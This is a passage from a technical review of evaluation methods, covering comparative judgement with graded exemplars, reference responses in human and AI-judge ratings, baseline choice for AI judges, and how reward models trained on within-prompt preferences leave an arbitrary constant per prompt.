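The CJ raters put the exemplars in the same order as the two experts but didn't space them evenly. The experts had placed them 15 points apart, while the CJ scores differed by 20 points between the lowest two and 4 between the next two. Some of this unevenness is error, since an SSR of 0.82 leaves each CJ score uncertain by about 6 points.

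Uneven steps can't explain the bunching, though. If raters had placed every text correctly among the exemplars, the last two columns would match however far apart the exemplars were. But benchmark raters put only 10% of texts above the exemplar scored 115, while the CJ results put 24% there. The raters seem to have avoided the upper end of the scale, as people do on ordinary rating scales. Bunching hardly affects the order of the texts, but it matters if a developer uses a fixed cut-off or trains a model on the size of the differences between scores.

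### Placing new work through pairwise choices

Raters can't bunch their scores if they never give any. Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer, in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*, propose finding a new text's place by comparing it only with texts whose values an earlier CJ exercise has already fixed. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Assessors compare a reference set in random pairs, and the Bradley-Terry model gives each reference text a permanent value.
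2. An assessor compares the new text with a random reference text from the middle of the scale.
3. The model estimates the new text's value from its results so far.
4. If the estimate is precise enough, or the text has reached a maximum number of comparisons, the algorithm stops.
5. Otherwise it picks the reference text closest in value to the new one and returns to step 3 after the assessor has compared them.

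In step 4, the algorithm applies the SSR formula to each new text separately, using the standard deviation of the reference set, $\sigma$, and the new text's standard error. If $\sigma$ is 2.13 logits, a reliability of 0.90 requires a standard error of 0.67. Each comparison adds at most 0.25 to the information, so reaching that standard error takes at least nine comparisons.

Ordinary adaptive pairing inflates SSR because lucky early results affect both texts in a pair. Here only the new text can move. To test the idea, Verhavert and colleagues had 15 examiners compare 160 economics essays from the International Baccalaureate, a school-leaving qualification. Each essay appeared 30 times, and SSR was 0.91. They then removed 20 essays and had ten of the same examiners place them again, using ten comparisons per essay. They repeated this with less reliable versions of the reference set, based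 on fewer of the original comparisons:

| SSR of reference set | Its standard deviation | Comparisons for all 20 essays to reach 0.70 | Standard deviation of the 20 essays after ten comparisons each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.75 | 76 | 3.40 |
| 0.70 | 2.64 | 78 | 3.26 |
| 0.80 | 2.33 | 95 | 2.88 |
| 0.91 | 2.13 | 105 | 2.23 |

Fixed reference values prevent inflation of the scale only if those values are accurate. In the original exercise, the 20 essays had a standard deviation of 2.15. The best reference set produced nearly the same standard deviation, but the worst produced one more than 50% larger.

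The worst set also seemed the most efficient, since essays reached a reliability of 0.70 after fewer comparisons. Verhavert and colleagues suggest that examiners were tired by the time they used the best set, or found its closely matched pairs too hard. A simpler explanation is that an unreliable reference set has a larger standard deviation, $\sigma$, and the formula lets the algorithm stop at a larger standard error when $\sigma$ is larger. The formula also treats the reference values as exact, so it doesn't account for errors in them. Verhavert and colleagues recommend a reference set with an SSR of at least 0.80, but the results in the last column are a reason to aim higher.

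In the simulations, 20 comparisons per text gave an average reliability of 0.93 with the algorithm and 0.77 with random pairs. The conditions favoured the algorithm because the reference values were exactly right, the simulated assessors followed the Bradley-Terry model, and the new texts varied so widely that random pairs were often very unequal.

These figures count comparisons per text, so they overstate the saving in assessors' time. A comparison with a reference text provides information about only one new text, instead of the two in an ordinary CJ comparison. When quality has a standard deviation of about 2 logits, close matching can roughly double the information from each comparison, so the two effects cancel out.

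In the economics essays, for example, ten comparisons per essay with the best reference set gave an average reliability of about 0.88. Scaling down from the original exercise suggests that random pairs would reach 0.88 with about 22 appearances per essay, which is 11 comparisons per essay because each comparison involves two essays. Verhavert and colleagues warn that the two kinds of reliability aren't fully comparable, but if the reference set saves one comparison per essay, it would take about 2,400 essays to offset the 2,400 comparisons used to calibrate it.

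A calibrated set is instead worth building because it lets assessors score new work at any time on the same scale as last year's. Ordinary CJ can do this only by mixing old and new work. A developer could use a calibrated set to test whether a new model's answers are better than its predecessor's, as long as the reference answers suit the new prompts.

### Choosing exemplars and using them on other tasks

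If every task needed its own exemplars, benchmark scales would be too expensive for most purposes. In a second experiment in the 2023 paper, Bouwer and colleagues tested how far a scale can stretch. Ten students scored 120 texts after 15 minutes of training. Five used exemplars from the sweets letter and five used exemplars from the Smurf letter. Both groups scored both kinds of letter, and then letters advising another pupil on how to get good marks for writing. The paper reports the reliability of five raters together, which the Spearman-Brown formula converts into figures for one:

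| Texts, compared with the exemplars | Sweets exemplars, one rater | Smurf exemplars, one rater |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic and genre | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| New topic, same genre | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| New topic and genre | 0.57 | 0.51 |

Changing the topic made no clear difference. Changing the genre lowered reliability with both sets of exemplars, though the drop was statistically significant only for the Smurf set. Raters also found the advice letters much harder to score. But every rater scored the advice letters last, so tiredness could have caused some of the drop, and practice could have made it smaller.

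The average scores are also encouraging for benchmark scales, because two separately built scales with different exemplars gave scores at nearly the same level. The two groups' averages for the same texts differed by only 1 point for the sweets letters, 4 for the Smurf letters and 2 for the advice letters, on a scale where one standard deviation is 15. Such close agreement would be less likely if one scale's exemplars came from stronger writers than the other's.

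*The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment* (Osborn Popp, Ryan and Thompson, 2009) compared scores given using two sets of exemplars. One set came from the pupils' own school year and the other from three different years. Raters scored the same pieces of writing with the same rubric, but the scores differed in both level and rank order. A developer can correct a shift in level by adding a constant, but that doesn't correct the order. Different raters used each set, so attributing the differences to the exemplars assumes that the raters would otherwise have scored alike.

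The problem is hard to detect because both sets of exemplars were correct. Writing that is "good" for a nine-year-old may be average in a set that includes work by eleven-year-olds. The same problem occurs with AI outputs when models improve. If all the exemplars come from an older model, most new answers may be as good as the top exemplar or better, and raters will have no better exemplar to compare them with.

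Chatbot prompts also cover many more genres than school letters. A scale made of complaint letters might work for other complaint letters, but reliability dropped for advice letters, which suggests that a developer would need separate exemplars for summaries, explanations and code. Raters can learn from exemplars how a serious factual error affects a score, but they need another way to check whether a new answer contains one.

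### Correcting scores afterwards

Survey researchers use exemplars differently, in a method called anchoring vignettes. Suppose a survey asks people in two countries to rate their own health from 1 to 5. A "3" may mean different things in each country, so the survey also asks everyone to rate the health of the same imaginary people, based on short descriptions. The researchers then record where each respondent's self-rating falls among the ratings they gave the imaginary people.

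The same correction could work for AI outputs. A developer would mix a few exemplars, without their scores, into every rater's batch. Suppose two raters score three exemplars and a new answer:

| | Exemplar 1 | Exemplar 2 | Exemplar 3 | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Strict rater | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Both raters put the new answer level with exemplar 2, so it gets the same corrected score from each. Three exemplars create seven possible positions, since an answer can be below all of them, level with one, between two neighbours or above all of them. Scoring answers by their position among the exemplars also corrects for differences in how raters space their scores, which subtracting each rater's average does not.

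The method assumes that raters apply the same standard to the exemplars as to everything else, and that they agree about the order of the exemplars. The exemplars have no clear positions on a rater's scale if the rater scores exemplar 2 above exemplar 3. If a very lenient rater gives a 5 to both exemplar 3 and a much better answer, no later correction can recover the difference between them.

Shared exemplars also help a developer who only wants to remove severity. Subtracting a rater's average over random outputs adds error that depends on which outputs the rater happened to get. If everyone scores the same $k$ exemplars, that error disappears, leaving only $\sigma_e^2/k$ in place of the severity variance, where $\sigma_e^2$ is the noise variance. With all the variances equal to 1, ten shared exemplars remove as much severity as 20 random outputs, and they still work when one rater gets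 all the good answers.

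## What is gained and lost by comparing every AI output with a reference?

Graded exemplars take time to choose and score, and one set rarely suits every prompt. Many researchers therefore give raters a single reference response for each prompt. In what seems to be the only randomised trial with human raters of AI outputs, a reference improved agreement in three of four comparisons. But if the judgments are equally noisy, measuring the differences between outputs takes at least twice as many comparisons when raters compare each output with a reference instead of with the other outputs.

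### Scoring against a text worth 100

In magnitude estimation, a rater scores something as a multiple of a standard. If the standard is a sentence with a score of 100, a sentence that seems twice as good gets 200 and one that seems half as good gets 50. *RankME* (2018) tested this on three systems that turn structured data into sentences. Three crowdworkers judged each of 300 outputs under each of three methods: a six-point scale, plain magnitude estimation, and a new version, also called RankME, in which they scored the outputs of several systems together. When workers judged each quality in a separate task, the intraclass correlations (ICC) were:

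| | Six-point scale | Reference | Reference plus other outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Magnitude estimation did better, but it also let raters choose their own numbers instead of using six fixed levels, so the reference may not explain all of the improvement. Showing the other outputs as well helped further, which fits Song and colleagues' finding that translators agree more when they see two translations together.

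The results were less favourable when workers judged all three qualities in one task. The ICC for informativeness was then 0.93 on the six-point scale, 0.59 with a reference and 0.72 with RankME. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) explains that the organisers of a competition between such systems still chose RankME to rank 20 entries and a baseline, partly for its consistency.

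### The randomised trial

Agreement could also rise merely because people tend to stay close to a number they have seen, which psychologists call anchoring bias. A reference worth 100 might pull everyone's scores towards 100. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) tested this in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* by randomly assigning 77 crowdworkers to score chatbot replies with or without a reference.

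The workers read 50 conversations from Reddit, each with replies from three chatbots. They scored every reply for readability (whether it was fluent and easy to understand) and coherence (whether it was relevant to the conversation). The reference was the reply that a person had actually written, with a score of 100 for both qualities. Workers without a reference could also use any numbers they liked. Some workers scored both qualities on one screen and others scored them on separate screens, again at random:

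| | ICC, no reference | ICC, reference | One rater, no reference | One rater, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, one screen | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Coherence, one screen | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Readability, separate screens | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Coherence, separate screens | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

The first two columns give the published figures. These seem to measure the reliability of the average rating from a whole group of 18 to 22 workers, because the figures are lower for smaller subgroups, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. For example, without a reference, the ICC for readability on one screen was 0.74 for all 18 workers, 0.67 for 13 of them and 0.44 for the other five, and each of these implies a reliability of 0.14 for one worker. The last two columns give the single-worker reliability for every group, calculated the same way. It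 was low even with a reference.

The reference raised the average score from 59 to 73 on one screen and from 61 to 69 on separate screens. But this bias alone can't explain the better agreement. If every score moves the same fraction of the way towards 100, the real differences between replies shrink in the same proportion as the workers' errors, and the ICC stays about the same. The reference more likely gave workers a common idea of what the numbers meant. Workers may also have scored replies by how closely they resembled the reference, which would raise agreement without making the scores more accurate.

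Workers with a reference took 20% longer on one screen and 8% longer on separate screens. The extra time was worthwhile on one screen, where reaching the same reliability without the reference would have taken 3.3 times as many workers for readability and 1.5 times as many for coherence. On separate screens, the reference made readability scores slightly less reliable. With about 20 people in each group, a few careless workers could account for some of these differences.

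The trial compared rating with a reference to rating with no fixed point, so it doesn't show whether a reference beats an ordinary five-point scale with a description of each level. Workers always saw the reference text and its score together, and Santhanam and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which one caused the effect. The chatbots were also far weaker than current ones. No later trial seems to have repeated the experiment with modern models, or to have randomly assigned raters of AI outputs to a full set of graded exemplars.

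### Weaker evidence from two other experiments

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, used human-written stories as references for stories by GPT-2, an early language model. One group of crowdworkers scored GPT-2's stories alone, three groups scored the human stories alone, and another group scored one of each side by side. The groups contained different people, but Karpinska and colleagues don't describe assigning them at random. For relevance to the prompt, on a five-point scale, the averages were:

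| | GPT-2 stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, one kind of story | 3.44 | 3.46, 3.71 and 3.71 |
| Crowdworkers, side by side | 2.70 | 3.49 |
| English teachers, one kind of story at a time | 2.54 | 3.82 |

Crowdworkers barely noticed that GPT-2's stories wandered off the subject until they saw them beside human-written ones. But the comparison didn't make workers agree more about how relevant GPT-2's stories were. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10 when they saw those stories alone and 0.06 when they saw them beside human ones. Alpha here measures agreement about which of GPT-2's stories were more relevant than others, so the wider gap between GPT-2 and human stories doesn't affect it. In this experiment, the reference made the average scores more accurate, but the individual labels were still almost useless.

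The teachers distinguished human stories from GPT-2's without seeing them together. They said they had needed to read 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, whereas most crowdworkers scored only one or two. A reference may therefore help most when raters have little experience of the task. Even so, the teachers thought scoring would have been easier with a human story beside each GPT-2 story.

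Examples shown before the task had a smaller effect in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021), where crowdworkers judged whether a person or GPT-3 had written a text. Workers with no training were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Those who first saw three practice texts with answers and explanations were right 55% of the time, and those who saw three pairs of texts were right 53% of the time. Agreement between workers (alpha) was 0.11 or lower for every kind of training. The examples did change what people paid attention to, since the share of their comments about content rather than style or grammar doubled to 50%. But Clark and colleagues had tested the untrained group earlier, and spotting AI text isn't the same as judging its quality.

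### Hidden references in listening tests

Audio researchers use a more elaborate design called MUSHRA, short for "multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor". A listener hears a recording labelled as the reference, then scores several versions of it from 0 to 100. These include an unlabelled copy of the reference and a deliberately degraded version, the low anchor. A listener who gives the hidden copy a poor score probably isn't listening carefully. The reference and the anchor also fix the ends of the scale, much as two exemplars can fix the zero and unit of a fitted scale.

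The design suits compressed music, because a compressed recording can't improve on the original. But a synthetic voice can sound different from a human recording without sounding worse. *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024) argues that listeners penalise such voices for failing to match the reference. It proposes keeping the human recording among the samples without telling listeners which one it is. With this change, the best system scored much closer to the human recording in a Tamil test, and the gap narrowed by a smaller amount in Hindi.

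The order of the systems stayed the same, so the bias mainly affected their distances from the reference. The gap shrank partly because listeners gave the human recording a lower score. But the gap was also smaller than in the original test when listeners compared each system directly with the recording.

### Comparing AI work with a professional's

Some researchers choose a reference because it is the standard they care about. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models could do professional work as well as people do. For each of 220 tasks from 44 occupations, such as accounting and nursing, a professional produced the reference work. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared it with AI models' work without being told which was which, though the models' writing style sometimes revealed it.

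The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, which is a kappa of about 0.42 if ties are rare and each side wins about half the comparisons. Expertise and a professional reference didn't remove disagreement. The reference may have reduced it, but there was no group without a reference to compare against.

Each comparison took over an hour on average. Three experts judged each of three outputs per task, so evaluating one model took 1,980 comparisons and roughly 2,000 hours of expert time. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

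### The statistical cost

How much is lost by using a reference depends on the question. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison between two equally good outputs provides 0.25 units of information, so after $m$ comparisons the estimated gap between them has a variance of $4/m$ squared logits.

Suppose there are $n$ outputs of nearly equal quality and the developer spreads $N$ comparisons evenly over all the pairs. Each pair gets $m = 2N/(n(n-1))$ comparisons. As before, each of the $n-2$ indirect routes through a third output is worth half as much as the direct one, so the total is

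$$m + \frac{(n-2)m}{2} = \frac{nm}{2} = \frac{N}{n-1}$$

comparisons' worth of information, which gives the estimated gap a variance of

$$\frac{4(n-1)}{N}$$

Now suppose that one of the $n$ outputs is the reference and every comparison includes it. Each of the others gets $N/(n-1)$ comparisons, so its gap from the reference has a variance of $4(n-1)/N$. The gap between two of the others contains both errors:

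$$\frac{4(n-1)}{N} + \frac{4(n-1)}{N} = \frac{8(n-1)}{N}$$

With ten outputs, including the reference, and 90 comparisons, the standard error of the gap between two non-reference outputs is 0.63 logits if the comparisons are spread evenly across pairs and 0.89 if they all include the reference. But the gap between an output and the reference is equally precise in both designs. A developer who only wants to know whether AI work matches a professional's therefore loses no precision by comparing every output with the professional's work.

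The cost is higher if the reference is an extra text that the developer doesn't need to rank. The variance of a gap between two of $n$ candidates is then $8n/N$:

| Candidates | Variance, direct comparisons | Variance, through an extra reference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4/N | 16/N | 4 |
| 3 | 8/N | 24/N | 3 |
| 10 | 36/N | 80/N | 2.2 |

Comparing outputs with a reference is least efficient when each prompt has only two answers, as is often the case in preference datasets. To measure the gap between the two answers equally precisely, a developer would need four times as many comparisons with a reference as direct comparisons between the answers.

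These figures assume that the reference is about as good as the candidates. If candidates beat it with probability $p$, each comparison provides $4p(1-p)$ of the maximum information. The last column of this table applies that to two equally good candidates:

| Reference loses | Information per comparison, as a share of the maximum | Comparisons needed, as a multiple of direct ones |
|---|---|---|
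| 50% | 100% | 4 |
| 80% | 64% | 6 |
| 90% | 36% | 11 |
| 95% | 19% | 21 |
| 99% | 4% | 101 |

Comparisons with a reference are uninformative when the reference nearly always wins or nearly always loses. Letting raters say "slightly better" or "much better" recovers some of the lost information, because two answers that both beat the reference can still get different labels.

### When a reference is still worth using

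A familiar reference might make each judgment less noisy. When the reference is one of the outputs of interest, comparing through it doubles the variance, so the standard deviation of the noise would have to be 29% lower to compensate. Thurstone's model suggests that a reference can achieve no more than this reduction. The noise in a comparison comes from the rater's impressions of both texts. If these impressions vary independently and equally, a rater who learns the reference so well that their impression of it never changes is left with only the other text's share of the noise. This halves the variance and lowers the standard deviation by the required 29%.

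So even a perfectly stable reference would only match direct comparison here, and judging two answers against a separate reference would still take twice as many comparisons. The studies above measured a reference's effect on scores, but not how much noise it removes from comparisons.

A reference can also save reading time. A rater who compares ten long answers with one reference has to remember only the reference, and reads 11 texts for ten comparisons. In ten random pairs of the same answers, each answer appears twice on average, and the rater may have to reread it, which could bring the total to 20 texts. If reading takes up most of the time, the time saved roughly cancels a doubling of the variance. With only two answers, a reference adds reading, because the rater has to read three texts instead of two.

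The best reason to use a fixed reference is that results from different months or teams can be compared on the same scale. Each new model only has to be compared with the reference, and its result doesn't depend on which other models are in the study. However, wins on different prompts mean the same thing only if the references are equally good. Professional work is a more stable standard than a particular model's output, but its quality also varies from one professional to another.

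No reference stays informative forever. Patwardhan and colleagues say their benchmark has no upper limit because they could replace the professional's work with work from stronger AI models. To keep the old results comparable, they would have to measure the gap between the old and new references. If the two are about equally good, 400 comparisons measure the gap with a standard error of 0.1 logits, or about 2.5 percentage points in the win rate. That error affects every comparison between a model tested against the old reference and one tested against the new, and testing more models doesn't reduce it. The reference should be replaced early, because 400 comparisons provide much less information about the gap if the new reference wins 95% of them.

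### Choosing a baseline for AI judges

Developers often replace human raters with AI models, known as AI judges, and compare every model's answers with those of one baseline model. Experiments on the choice of baseline use AI judges because paying people to make so many comparisons would be too expensive. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had five AI judges each compare every pair of 22 models on 750 prompts, which produced about 866,000 judgments. They then ranked the models again using only the comparisons with one baseline, and repeated this with each of the 22 models as the baseline.

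Models of middling strength made the best baselines. With one judge, using Gemma 3 27B as the baseline reversed the order of about 5 of the 231 pairs of models in the full ranking. Using the strongest model, o3, reversed about 21, and using the weak Llama 4 Maverick reversed 20. The pattern was similar with the other judges and on a second set of prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the choice of baseline mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

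The reason is the same as in the table of win rates. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave little information about how the others compared. Even with five possible verdicts, from a clear loss to a clear win, two models got different verdicts on only 45% of prompts when o3 was the baseline, compared with 61% for the best baseline.

Suppose one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts that separate them. Detecting this difference reliably takes 617 such prompts, which means about 1,010 prompts in total with the best baseline and 1,370 with o3 as the baseline. The benchmark has 750 prompts, so it can't reliably distinguish models this close with any of the baselines.

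Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise comparing every pair directly when there are two or three models. Three models form three pairs, so this takes no more sets of comparisons than using an outside baseline. For longer rankings, they recommend a baseline from the middle of the group. Ten prompts were enough for them to identify the worst baselines. However, the middle moves up as models improve, so today's most informative baseline won't be the most informative next year, and changing it creates the linking problem described above.

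At best, a baseline reproduces the judge's own ranking with fewer comparisons. Even when the judges compared every pair, their rankings agreed only moderately with a public ranking based on people's votes. The judge in the example above ordered about 58 of the 231 pairs the opposite way from the public ranking.

Arabzadeh and Clarke (2024), in *A Comparison of Methods for Evaluating Generative IR*, suggest keeping the best known response to each query and comparing later responses with it. They warn that an arbitrary earlier response could be so poor that the judge is comparing two bad answers, which produces "nothing but noise". They therefore used passages that people had already judged relevant. Keeping the best response avoids bad references but raises the standard over time, so a 40% win rate this year may represent better responses than a 60% win rate last year.

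### Circular preferences

Ranking models by comparing each with a baseline assumes that their results against the baseline predict their results against each other. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which this assumption failed for AI judges. In one, the ranking changed with the choice of baseline.

Suppose a judge prefers B to the baseline 60% of the time and the baseline to A 55% of the time. Multiplying the odds gives a predicted 65% win rate for B over A. If the judge prefers A to B 55% of the time when comparing them directly, a ranking based on the baseline comparisons puts the two in the wrong order.

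The researchers who found these cycles suggest choosing pairs during the evaluation, but such adaptive pairing can inflate scales. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think cycles on single prompts mostly average out over a whole benchmark. Their results support this in part: once there were about 600 prompts, the average baseline matched the human ranking about as well as the full set of comparisons did. But o3 remained a poor baseline even with more prompts, so averaging isn't enough for every baseline.

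The same error could occur with human raters. As with adaptive pairing, some direct comparisons between the candidates can expose it. In the example, about 100 comparisons of A with B would normally be enough.

### Showing AI judges a reference or an example

AI judges can also use the professional references in GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to imitate the experts, and it agreed with them 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used three small general-purpose models, which agreed with each other on 72% to 77% of comparisons. One of them matched human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, but with so few, its true rate of agreement could be from about 55% to 84%.

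In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) gave an AI judge two, four or eight other responses, without scores, alongside the one it had to score. The judge's scores matched the target scores better with these extra responses, and eight worked best. However, Jain and Chopra had asked another model to write responses worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and used those numbers as the targets instead of human scores. The extra responses may only have helped the judge recognise how the other model wrote responses at each level.

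Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, used a harder test with known answers. For each of 1,753 prompts, an AI judge scored four responses from 1 to 10, and it was right only if it gave the best one the highest score, with no tie. In some versions, the judge also saw a response to a different prompt with a score that the same model had given it earlier:

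| What the judge saw | Correct, one score per response | Correct, average of eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| A good response with its score | 72.4% | within 0.2 points of 81.5% |
| A bad response with its score | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One sentence on what to look for | 74.7% | 83.6% |

A scored example helped a little when the judge scored each response once, but not when it scored each one eight times. A good example from another category, such as mathematics instead of safety, worked as well as one from the same category. Telling the judge what to look for helped more and cost almost nothing.

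The small gain makes sense because one judge scored all four responses to each prompt, so its severity cancelled out in comparisons between them. An example could only reduce random variation in the judge's scores, and averaging eight scores already does that. Human raters who each score different outputs also differ in severity, which an example could correct. The small gain for an AI judge is therefore weak evidence that examples don't help people.

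## What can a reward model learn from each kind of label?

If a reward model is trained only on preferences between answers to the same prompt, it can't learn whether a good answer to one prompt is better than a good answer to another. It can learn this from ratings, but ratings also depend on how harsh each rater is.

### An unknown constant for every prompt

A Bradley-Terry scale has no true zero, and if raters only compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt has its own arbitrary zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the rewards $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y)+c(x)$ give the same preference probabilities for any function $c$ of the prompt.

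Suppose 90% of raters prefer answer A about boiled eggs to answer C. On a second prompt, about getting red wine out of a carpet, 75% prefer answer D to answer E. Two reward models might score the four answers like this:

| Answer | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A (eggs, better) | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| C (eggs, worse) | 0 | 0 |
| D (carpet, better) | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| E (carpet, worse) | 0 | 3.0 |

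Both models predict the 90% and the 75% correctly, so they have the same training loss. But the first ranks A above both carpet answers, and the second ranks it below both. Adding raters would make the estimates of the two gaps more precise, but it wouldn't help us choose between the models.

A real reward model calculates its constants from features of the prompt, so similar prompts will usually get similar constants, but the labels never correct them. *InfAlign* (2024) used a reward model trained on helpfulness preferences to score 100 answers to each of ten prompts. The relation between an answer's score and its rank varied from prompt to prompt, so the same score could mean a very good answer to one prompt and an ordinary answer to another. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in quality, since language models answer some prompts better than others, but preferences between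 answers to the same prompt can't separate those differences from the arbitrary constants.

### When the constant matters

It makes no difference to a developer who picks the best of several answers to one prompt, because they all have the same constant. In theory it makes no difference to RLHF either. A lemma from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) restates, covers rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, they lead to the same best model. That model gives each answer a probability proportional to

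$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. A constant multiplies this by the same factor for every answer to the prompt, and the factor cancels when the probabilities have to add up to 1.

The constant can add noise in actual training, which uses a few sampled answers. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues sampled four answers per prompt and subtracted the average reward of the other three from each answer's reward, which also removes the constant.

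The constant does matter for filtering. A developer who keeps every answer with a score above 2 would keep only A with the first reward model, but A, D and E with the second. Wang and colleagues' best preference-trained model scored a set of test answers from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. They advise using such models only to compare answers to the same prompt. Their model trained on ratings from 0 to 4 can support a fixed cut-off, since a 3 means "mostly helpful" on any prompt.

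Adding a constant to one judge's scores for a prompt can't change which answer wins when the scores are combined by weighted average, as in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), although the judges still need a common unit. With some other methods, a constant can change the winner. Suppose a developer takes the lower of a helpfulness score and a safety score, so that an answer has to do well on both. If one answer scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and another scores 2 for each, the second wins. If the safety model's constant for that prompt were 5 higher, the safety scores would be 6 and 7, so the lower scores would be 3 and 2 and the first answer would win.

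The usual tests of reward models don't detect bad constants. *WildReward* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks mainly check the ranking of answers to the same prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) instead has reward models select answers from many prompts at once and checks the quality of the selection.

### Ratings, and preferences across prompts

The most direct remedy is to train the reward model to predict ratings, usually by minimising the squared difference between its score and the rater's. Adding a constant to all the model's scores for one prompt then makes the fit worse. But if one rater scores all the answers to a prompt, a strict rater has the same effect on the ratings as bad answers. Assigning raters at random averages out some of this effect over similar prompts. Graded exemplars should help more with ratings than with preferences, because they mainly reduce differences in how strict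 raters are.

*WildReward* uses ratings on one scale for all prompts, inferred from what real users wrote to chatbots. It reports that a reward model trained on these ratings gave scores that were more consistent across prompts than those of conventional reward models.

Preferences don't teach a reward model how high its scores should be, even if it scores each answer separately. The reward model in *PaTaRM* (2025) scores single answers against a rubric, but it learns only from preferences, and its training rewards it for scoring the preferred answer higher on average. Raising both answers' scores equally would meet that goal just as well, so the level of the scores has to come from the rubric and the underlying language model.

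Another remedy is to ask raters to compare answers to different prompts. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024), average agreement was 68% for these comparisons and 67.5% for comparisons of answers to the same prompt. In one example, two answers had each lost to a better answer to their own prompt, so ordinary preferences would record both only as losers. When people compared the two with each other, they preferred the one that at least answered its question to the one that failed to give a proper chili recipe.

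The agreement figures are encouraging, but not quite as good as they look. Answers to different prompts should differ more in quality than answers to the same prompt, so they should be easier to compare and agreement should be higher. Agreement hardly rose, which may mean that people find cross-prompt comparisons harder. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) says that these comparisons make sense if people judge all answers by one standard. It also warns that the standard may change too abruptly between prompts for a model to carry over what it has learned.

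Sun and colleagues calculate that raters who pick the better of two answers to the same prompt 67.5% of the time would be right on 72.5% of random pairs across prompts, where differences in quality are wider. This assumes that prompts differ in average quality as much as answers to one prompt do. Part of the gain only reflects which prompt got better answers. Even so, in experiments with 40,000 simulated labels, reward models trained on cross-prompt preferences were better at picking the best of 500 answers to a single prompt. The benefit was largest when answers to the same prompt were close in quality.

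However, those labels came from another reward model, and their errors depended only on the gap between its scores. The simulation therefore assumed that people compare responses to different prompts as reliably as responses to the same prompt. If that reward model had itself learned from same-prompt preferences, its cross-prompt labels also reflected the arbitrary constants in its own scores.

### Measuring reward from a reference

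A developer can also set the zero point after training. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reward model on people's comparisons of summaries, then shifted its scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. This made the scores easier to interpret, but shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change how the constants differ between prompts.

Subtracting the reference's score separately for each prompt removes them:

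$$r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})$$

Suppose raters' preferences put the egg reference 1.2 logits below A and the carpet reference 0.6 below D. Both reward models in the earlier table then give A a score of 1.2 and D a score of 0.6. But a cut-off on these scores marks the same quality for both prompts only if the two references are equally good. Any error in a reference's score also shifts the scores of all answers to that prompt. If the reward model's errors are independent and equally large for all answers, subtracting the reference's score doubles the error variance.

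Using the average score of several sampled answers as the reference reduces this error. A developer could also replace each answer's score with its rank among such answers, as in the *InfAlign* comparison. But even a prompt that the language model can't answer properly has a top 10% of answers, so ranks don't show whether an answer is good enough to keep.

### Calibrating preferences with a rubric

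Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, recover the missing constants by adding a few absolute judgments to the preferences. They work on search results, where the query plays the part of the prompt. An AI judge first compares the documents found for each query, which gives each document a Bradley-Terry value $u_i$. The judge then answers five yes/no questions about each document, from whether it is on the right topic to whether it treats the topic in depth. A model from educational testing connects the two:

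$$P(\text{document } i \text{ passes question } c) = \operatorname{logistic}\big(\gamma_c(\tau_j u_i + \alpha_j - \beta_c)\big)$$

Here $\beta_c$ is the question's difficulty and $\gamma_c$ is how sharply it separates good documents from bad ones. Both are the same for all queries. For query $j$, $\alpha_j$ is the constant and $\tau_j$ corrects the unit.

For example, suppose $\gamma_c$ and $\tau_j$ are both 1. The question of whether a document directly answers the query has a difficulty of 0.71. If a document with a Bradley-Terry value of 0 passes it half the time, that query's constant must be 0.71. If a document with the same value for another query passes only 12% of the time, the second query's constant is −1.28, which shifts all of its documents down by about 2 logits relative to the first query's.

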